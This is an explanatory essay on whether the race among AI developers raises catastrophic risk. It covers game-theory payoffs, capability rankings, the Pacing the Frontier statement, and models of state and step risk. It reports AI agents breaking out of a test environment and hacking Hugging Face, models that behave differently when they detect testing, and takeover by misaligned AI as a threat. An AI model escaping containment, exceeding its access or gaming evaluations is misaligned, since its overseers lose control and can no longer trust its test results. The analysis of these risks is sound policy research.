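# Whether racing to develop advanced AI raises catastrophic risk, and how developers' stated aims are assessed

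## What racing means and which risks are at issue

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several leading companies warn that such systems could be dangerous and say that making them safe is part of their purpose. Some politicians treat the competition as a matter of national power. Researchers, officials and developers disagree about whether the competition makes a catastrophe more likely, and about how far outsiders should trust developers' stated aims.

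Definitions of AGI vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than that. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The choice of definition mostly affects when AGI would be reached, since a stricter definition takes longer to meet.

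Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its future. AI could cause such harm in several ways. People could misuse it, for instance to design a biological weapon. States could end up at war without intending to. Rendall and colleagues point out that military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and that states can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One state could also gain lasting dominance over the rest.

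Arguments about racing focus most on the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Connor Martin, a fellow at a US think tank, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". By the definition above, the loss of control was only partial, because the agents acted against OpenAI's intentions but the company could still identify them and move to contain them afterwards.

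### Three things that people call racing

People use "racing" to say that the whole field is moving fast, to say that rivals are competing to be first, or to accuse a particular developer of cutting safety work to gain time. Only the second is a race in the strict sense, a competition in which finishing first brings a reward that finishing second does not.

AI development can move fast without being a race. A company that owned every advanced chip in the world and had no competitors might still double the capability of its models every few months because its owners wanted revenue soon. Whether it skimped on safety would depend on its managers, since no rival would be putting pressure on them.

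Suppose chips were so scarce that a year's worth of today's progress took a decade, and two companies each believed that whoever reached AGI first would take the entire market. Progress would be slow, but the rivalry would be intense, and either company might skip a round of testing to finish a month ahead of the other.

The distinction matters in practice. A limit on chip production would slow both companies in the second example without reducing their rivalry. If they merged instead, the rivalry would end, but the new company could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

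### Three causal links in dispute

Most arguments about whether racing is dangerous rest on one or more of three causal claims. People often accept one and reject another, so two people can agree that racing is bad and still want quite different policies.

One claim is that rivalry reduces safety investment, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer devotes to lowering risk instead of raising capability. Computers running safety tests can't train the next model at the same time, and a developer that fears losing will want to use them for training. Rendall and colleagues expect a "race to the bottom" on safety practices and on the regulation of them. A counterargument is that customers and regulators punish unsafe products, and that some safety work also makes a model more useful. If so, competition could increase safety investment. The size and direction of the effect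 are an empirical question.

Another claim is that the sooner AGI is built, the less researchers will know about making it safe. If they learn how to control AI systems at a roughly steady rate, they will know less in 2028 than in 2035, so an AGI built in 2028 will be riskier regardless of who builds it or how few rivals they have. The case for pacing, or deliberately limiting capability development to a speed that safety work can match, depends on this claim. Martin describes the hope behind pacing as adding enough drag to get the guardrails right in time. Sceptics answer that researchers learn most from studying advanced models, so they would learn little from extra years without them.

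The last claim is that it matters who arrives first. Rendall and colleagues note that some writers think the first state or company to reach superintelligence could take over the world. If so, its values and caution would matter a great deal, and a careful developer might lower the risk by winning. But who wins matters much less if the lead lasts only a few weeks. It also matters less if nobody knows how to control such a system, since even a well-meaning developer would then lose control of it.

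Someone who believes both that rivalry reduces safety spending and that the first developer to build advanced AI gains lasting power may conclude that a careful developer should join the race, even if it would prefer that nobody raced. Someone who cares only about how soon advanced AI arrives would worry nearly as much about a monopolist with all the chips as about a race.

### How to read a payoff table

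Martin thinks the leading companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. The prisoner's dilemma comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Suppose developers A and B each choose between going carefully and hurrying. In each cell, the left number is A's payoff and the right number is B's. Higher is better, and a payoff should count everything the developer cares about, including its own fear of catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative and don't measure real risk.

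| | B goes carefully | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes carefully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, A does better by hurrying whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by hurrying. The table is symmetrical, so B also does better by hurrying. Both therefore hurry and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful.

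The bottom-right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A would drop from 1 to 0 if it switched to care while B kept hurrying. The top-left cell is not an equilibrium, although both developers prefer it, because either one could move from 3 to 4 by hurrying while the other took care. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone in it and persist even if both developers sincerely regret it.

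These conclusions depend on the numbers in the table. If hurrying alone were worth 2 instead of 4, mutual care would also be an equilibrium, and the two developers might need only assurance that the other would take care. Which table real developers and states face is disputed.

### Risk when AGI arrives, and risk over a period

People who quote a probability of catastrophe may have either of two quantities in mind. One is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives. The other is the total probability of catastrophe by some date. If AGI is the only danger under consideration, and any catastrophe follows soon after its arrival, then

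P(catastrophe by 2040) = P(AGI arrives by 2040) × P(catastrophe, given arrival).

In another example with invented numbers, a fast world has a 90% chance of developing AGI by 2040 and a 10% chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives, so the risk of catastrophe by 2040 is 9%. A slower world has only a 40% chance of developing AGI by then, but its builders are more careless and the chance of catastrophe on arrival is 15%, so the risk by 2040 is 6%. The slower world looks safer up to 2040, but most of its risk comes later. If AGI eventually arrives in both worlds, the slower one has the higher total risk, at 15% compared with 10%.

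A fuller total would include other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. These are state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world is exposed to them, while step risks come with each new advance. Delaying AGI may lower the risk at its arrival but raise the total risk, if AGI would have removed some of those dangers sooner.

### Who is competing, and how close they are

Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The leaders are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI usually some way behind. Their main Chinese competitors include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Governments take part less directly. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China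 does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so points can be roughly converted into months. The table applies that rate to each developer's best model released by 2 August 2026.

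| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | under 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | about 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | about 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | about 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | about 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | about 7 |
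| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | about 7 |

The scores are imprecise. OpenAI's score falls well within Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which runs from 159 to 166. The months also only approximate a developer's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, because a rival may move faster or slower than the trend.

The order did not last long. By late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, which Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. On 28 October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports Google's claim that Carbon ranked first on a different scorecard, the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place on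 that index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. It also set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. That five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at the usual rate.

OpenAI replied within eight days by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beats Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The independent ranking, however, put Astra second to Fable. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later. It ranked third with 61 points and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini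 4 Neon* (2026). In mid-November, four points separated the three companies' best models.

Leads used to last longer. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026). Users now show only a slight preference among the leading models. On a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for one, the top four companies were within 25 rating points of one another in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the standard chess rating formula, a 25-point gap means that the higher-rated model wins about 54% of the votes. Which model leads also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set the record in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 at programming, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on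 math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind these closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, since 8 points at the trend rate would be nearly seven months. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Any estimate from four to eight months seems defensible. Chinese models lag behind American ones by a similar amount. In an older comparison that starts in 2023, Epoch AI found an average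 lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

All these figures compare public releases. A developer that tests a finished model for three months before releasing it will look three months further behind than it is, so cautious developers may rank lower than they should.

A close race between developers does not mean that any of them is near to building the advanced AI they are competing to develop. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

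### What the three leading developers say they are for

OpenAI says in its Charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic describes its purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

These are stated aims, meaning public descriptions of what a developer is trying to achieve. They are so broad that an outsider could hardly prove a breach. A commitment is a public promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer kept it. The three companies have also made commitments, some of them about when they would stop or slow down.

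## The view that racing raises catastrophic risk

People who believe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are sincere about safety can still think the race between them is dangerous. Competition could lead careful developers to take fewer precautions, or leave them too little time to make their precautions effective. Some critics also argue that racing isn't worth the risk even for the country most likely to win.

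*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues in detail that racing raises catastrophic risk. It rejects the claim that a country, usually the United States, serves its own interests by putting speed first to build AGI before anyone else. A country that acted on this claim would avoid rules that slowed its own developers and would try to slow its rivals. People who favor racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon and that the first country to control it could dominate all the others. They also assume that national security depends on who gets there first, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. The paper begins by granting these assumptions and argues that racing would still be a mistake.

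Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the same approach to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that the assumptions that make a race look necessary also make it extremely dangerous.

Much of Katzke and Futerman's argument starts from the assumptions of those who seek military dominance, so it works only on people who share them. A company that wants to be first because customers pay more for the best model gets no reason to slow down from that part of the argument. The parts of the case about testing and research time apply to companies as much as to states.

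### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race to superintelligence. A rival could win, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI.

At most one side can win, and it may not be the side that started the race. A country's efforts could even help its rival. Katzke and Futerman point out that the rival could catch up at little cost if its spies stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its security.

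A race could cause a war if one side feared that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. Nuclear powers deter one another by being able to retaliate after an attack. If superintelligence could take that ability away, a state that saw a rival getting close would have a reason to attack the rival's data centers first, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions that might prevent this, and think that none of them helps the case for racing:

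- The rival might not realize how important superintelligence is. But then it wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to race against it.
- The project might stay secret. But its energy use, construction and supply chains would be hard to hide.
- The rival might hold off because it expected to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over seemingly harmless computing. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

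A race could also lead to war even if neither state planned to stop the other's project. A state that was falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state that feared, even mistakenly, that a rival could find its submarines might be quick to fire in a crisis. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

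Katzke and Futerman argue that the military advantage that makes racing attractive comes with a greater risk of losing control of the AI. For one state to gain such an advantage, its AI would have to improve very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. Fast improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on stronger ones. An AI system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the country that built it. By this argument, people who expect a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that loss is.

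They also think that an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect. The few people in charge of a superintelligent system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. One is a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't act as its designers or users intend. People could also use obedient AI to seize power, or states could start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could end in collapse. Or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI because anyone who refused would fall behind. Solving alignment would remove only the first danger, so supporters of racing can't rely on technical research alone. As an invented example, if each of five independent dangers had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring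 would be about 23%, and removing one danger would lower that only to about 19%.

### How haste could lead to catastrophe

Critics of racing describe several ways in which haste could cause a disaster. Each depends on assumptions that could be false.

A developer in a hurry may test its models less. Whether this matters depends on what the tests can find and what the developer would do about a bad result. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, so even a thorough test may miss something. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasize the developer's response, using a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which development is safe as long as the developer can safely handle its AI's capabilities. Tests show when the AI is about to exceed that limit, but they help only if the developer can then stop. A race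 could make stopping harder, and so make testing less useful even if developers ran just as many tests.

Competition can also encourage safety work, but perhaps only of some kinds. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing common accidents, but they neglect rare catastrophes because preventing them brings no reliable advantage over rivals. If that is right, a developer's products could become more dependable while the risk of catastrophe rose. The paper's evidence for this neglect includes press reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, but such reports can't show how much testing the companies would have done without rivals.

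Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long. For example, researchers would have three months with a model, instead of six, before a more capable one replaced it. Even if they can learn only from the latest models, they should then know less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

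This argument assumes that halving the time roughly halves the research. If AI systems did most of the safety research and worked twice as fast, three months might be as useful as six. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competitors to put most of that AI labor into building more capable systems instead. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how companies and governments would divide their resources.

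Racing also encourages secrecy, because developers don't want rivals to copy their ideas. The public and lawmakers then know less about the risks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project would be impossible to hide from a rival state, but would escape public scrutiny. These claims are compatible, because satellites can find a data center without revealing whether the model inside it failed a safety test. But secrecy does harm only if it hides information that outsiders would have used to reduce the danger. It can also help by making models harder to steal.

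Racing would also give societies less time to adapt. Better AI won't by itself keep criminals from getting hold of dangerous systems, or produce a treaty that stops the loser of a race from starting a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation and public debate are slow, and that nobody can speed them up at will. But their argument depends on governments using the time gained by not racing, and if lawmakers act only after a disaster, five more years of warning may achieve little.

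Finally, developers and states that fear losing may take bigger risks. Katzke and Futerman give a hypothetical example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers just as bad. A state that cared only about its own survival would go ahead and accept a 10% chance of human extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model of such a race, in which the size of the disaster can become irrelevant to the decision because it would hit every player equally.

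People gamble in this way only if they think losing would be nearly as bad as catastrophe and that taking less care would improve their chances of winning. A company that expects to finish last even if it skips every test gains nothing by skipping them. The danger grows with the number of competitors, because the least cautious can decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects can have been near the frontier, so this part of the problem is smaller than the number suggests.

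Rivalry matters most for testing, secrecy and gambling. Fast development would leave researchers and governments short of time even without it.

Many specialists find these mechanisms plausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, includes competition among its risks. One participant revised their scores after concluding that severe disasters could result from companies cutting corners on safety and feeling pressure to deploy. Such comments show what informed people fear, but not how often it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety and that researchers need to establish its effects in each setting.

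### Whether winning would be worth it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, but then question it. Advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose AI was slightly less capable. If AI develops through a long series of levels, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rivals were at level 15 to dominate them.

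They give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to build. Followers often need fewer resources to catch up than leaders need to advance, partly because they can train their own models on the leader's outputs. They can also steal the leader's model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would keep out the most determined state hackers. A country that feared permanent defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Military strength also depends partly on how many weapons a country can make, and software alone may not change that quickly.

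The main objection is that AI could start to improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few weeks would become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid change would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. They admit that none of these points is conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of winning only modestly.

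Critics who doubt that AGI would let one country dominate the others weaken part of their own case against racing. If they are right, a rival would have less reason to start a war to stop another country from getting AGI first. Leaders might still attack because they wrongly believed that AGI would bring dominance. But a critic who says both that the race is likely to cause a war and that the winner would gain little has to explain why leaders would misjudge the gain so badly.

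### How racing makes rivals race, and what to do instead

Racing also changes what a country's rivals believe. If the United States treats AGI as a contest for world dominance, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to compete and that an agreement is impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could make talk of a race self-fulfilling. In 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, noting that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and that researchers still moved freely between countries.

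In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought it was far from clear that the United States and China were racing. They point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely on their own. This is a reason for governments not to start a race, but it applies less to the American companies, which are already competing closely with one another.

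Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss two alternatives, deterrence and cooperation. In the best-known deterrence plan, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival project to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. If data centers became hard to hack, states would have to threaten missile strikes instead. More efficient training methods would also eventually let developers work without large, visible data centers, so deterrence probably could not stop progress for good.

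Katzke and Futerman are more confident about cooperation. States could agree on mandatory safety tests, collaborate on safety research, or jointly refrain from building AGI until they know how to control it. Inspections would help each side check that the other was complying, and economic sanctions could punish cheating. They think an agreement limited to superintelligence would be easier to check than one covering all military AI, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers and would stand apart from ordinary civilian AI. They see a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than technology.

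### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that once AI systems can do AI research, progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to impose a slower pace if necessary, but they didn't ask for a pause.

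The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. A GitHub user saved a copy of the list on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 were from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By mid-September the total had reached 1,386.

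The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes the argument as saying that no company or country can slow down alone. The signatories made the weaker claim that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company that is under pressure or unwilling to stop could still change its mind.

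The statement is useful evidence because the people who signed it would feel the pressure themselves. But companies also have a reason to blame competition, because it gives them an excuse to carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the statement wasn't simply a protest by staff against their employers. The signatories also didn't all agree. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

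### The objection that nobody can choose a world without a race

If nobody will slow down alone, the case against racing may compare the race with a world in which nobody races, which no country can choose. Each country can choose only whether to race itself. If a country's rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger will be there whatever the country does. Joining in might add a little to the risk of catastrophe but greatly reduce the chance that the rival ends up dominating it.

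Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection themselves. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is ever certain to race. A country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race, and it can reduce that likelihood further through deterrence or offers of cooperation.

Uncertainty about whether the rival will race is not enough to support that reply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a bad outcome is 20% if both countries race, 30% if only the rival races and 2% if neither does, where a bad outcome is either a catastrophe or domination by the rival. Suppose also that the rival will definitely race if the first country does. Holding back is then safer only if the chance that the rival races anyway is below about 64%. If that chance were 70%, racing would be safer, even though the rival might not have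 raced.

Katzke and Futerman answer that a race is so dangerous that a country doesn't need much confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. In the example, if the chance of a bad outcome when both race were 28% instead of 20%, holding back would be better unless the rival was more than about 93% likely to race. They therefore think that even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement, since each side would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to hold back too. In a later paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

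How well this answers the objection depends on whether an agreement is achievable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't estimate how likely one is, and they concede that without cooperation, racing may look like one of the few ways for a state to protect itself. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest is therefore much stronger if the United States and China can make a deal.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country that learns how to align AI could share the method with its competitors, even without a deal. It has a reason to do so because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

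## The view that speed, or being first, lowers the risk

Some people accept that AGI could cause a catastrophe but think that building it sooner would be safer. They argue that the world is already in danger and should get through this period quickly, or that a pause would only lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. Others care more about who builds it first, because a careful country with a long lead could use some of that time to work on safety. Another argument is that people will die of old age and disease while the world waits. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

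### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

The case for speed often starts from the distinction between state risks, which build up over time, and step risks, which come with each advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* gives an asteroid strike as an example of a state risk, since one is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. The size of a step risk generally doesn't depend on how long the step takes. Living below a cracked dam carries a state risk, while draining the reservoir through its rusty gates carries a step risk. The entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

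Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use an economic model to show how speed can reduce state risk. They begin with the hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs in a short period, given that it has not yet occurred. In their simplest version, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is:

X = ∫ [δ(A) / speed at A] dA

P(survival) = e^(−X)

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard at that level, and X is the total hazard over the time people spend at all levels. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level, so X halves. As an invented example, if X were 1, the chance of survival would be about 37%. Doubling the speed would lower X to 0.5 and raise that chance to about 61%.

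Faster progress may make next year more dangerous, because it brings risky technologies sooner, but it lowers the risk summed over all years, since people spend fewer years with each technology. If technology never becomes safe, that sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster can't make survival less likely.

In this model, permanently halting technological development would eventually end in catastrophe. If technology stood still with a hazard of 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving five. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People might be safer for a while, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

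Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard to fall toward zero, but the simple model gives no reason to expect that. The paper argues that richer societies will pay more for safety, because as people get richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The hazard could then follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising and later falling, as pollution has sometimes done in growing economies. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

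The gain from speed can be small, however. In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a hazard of 0.1% a year and a 65% chance of long-term survival. Instantly moving all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so an extra one-off risk of just over 1% would cancel the gain. These numbers illustrate the model and don't measure real risk.

### Why faster AI is different from faster progress

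In the model, every technology speeds up together, which isn't true of a race to AGI. Racing developers speed up AI capability, but nothing guarantees that alignment research, defenses against pandemics or legislation will keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while the tools and policies that keep people safe improve at their old pace. In that case, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

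The case for speed is also weaker for step risks, which come with each new technology. If each technology carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives, speed doesn't change the total. The economist Charles Jones compares this to Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not on how long they wait between pulls. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, speed increases the total. For example, if doubling the pace of development halves the dangerous period but makes each year four times as dangerous, the total hazard doubles.

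In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that if hurrying makes experiments more dangerous, growth may need a limit, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest course, but it doesn't show that AI is now advancing too slowly, since half the current speed would also be above zero.

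The claim that wealth brings safety also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. In a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection matters for AI because such fear is strongest in a race. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulation, since one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their analysis is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

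*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which AI drives growth and does nothing to reduce the danger. In this model, faster growth raises the hazard of extinction, and a fairly risk-averse planner would accept very little of that hazard however fast the economy grew. The two models reach different results mainly because only one lets society spend its new wealth on safety.

Another participant in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years, when people discussing AI mostly think about the next 20 to 100. If AGI is only a few years away, societies have little time to get richer and then change their priorities.

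A related argument is that humanity might face less total risk if superintelligence arrived before other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology that lets almost anyone cause a catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that if superintelligence came first, humanity might have to survive only the risk from AI, because a safe superintelligence could deal with the other dangers, whereas if it came last, humanity would have to survive them all. The paper responds that governments could change the order by slowing the other dangerous technologies and speeding up defenses, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. This would avoid hurrying AI, but it requires governments to control research in several fields at once.

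### How much safety a year of delay must buy

State risk is a reason to want AGI early, and safety research is a reason to wait. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose that the world faces a state risk of 1% a year until AGI arrives, and that AGI's arrival carries a step risk but ends the state risk if all goes well.

| | Risk before arrival | Risk at arrival | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
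| **Arrival in 10 years** | 9.6% | 20% | 27.6% |
| **Arrival in 20 years, much safer** | 18.2% | 10% | 26.4% |
| **Arrival in 20 years, slightly safer** | 18.2% | 15% | 30.5% |

Each total is 1 minus the product of the chances of surviving the two stages. If AGI arrives in 10 years, the world has a 90.4% chance of surviving until then and an 80% chance of surviving AGI itself, which gives a 72.4% chance of surviving both.

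If ten more years of research halve the arrival risk from 20% to 10%, waiting is slightly safer overall. If they lower it only to 15%, waiting is riskier overall, even though AGI itself is safer. The break-even point is an arrival risk of about 11.5%. Whether waiting is safer overall therefore depends on how much safer each year of delay makes AGI.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a general rule from a 2021 model by Binder. The best time to stop waiting is when the percentage rate at which safety is improving equals the background hazard rate. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a safe arrival grows by about 1% a year. If the arrival risk starts at 20%, the first year of delay would have to reduce that risk to about 19.2%.

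The result also depends heavily on the size of the state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of 1.85% for the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade, or just under 0.2% a year, though they say people may dispute it. With a state risk of 0.2% a year, ten years of delay would need to lower the arrival risk only from 20% to about 18%. For someone who also counts a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions but leaves survivors, a state risk of 1% a year might be reasonable.

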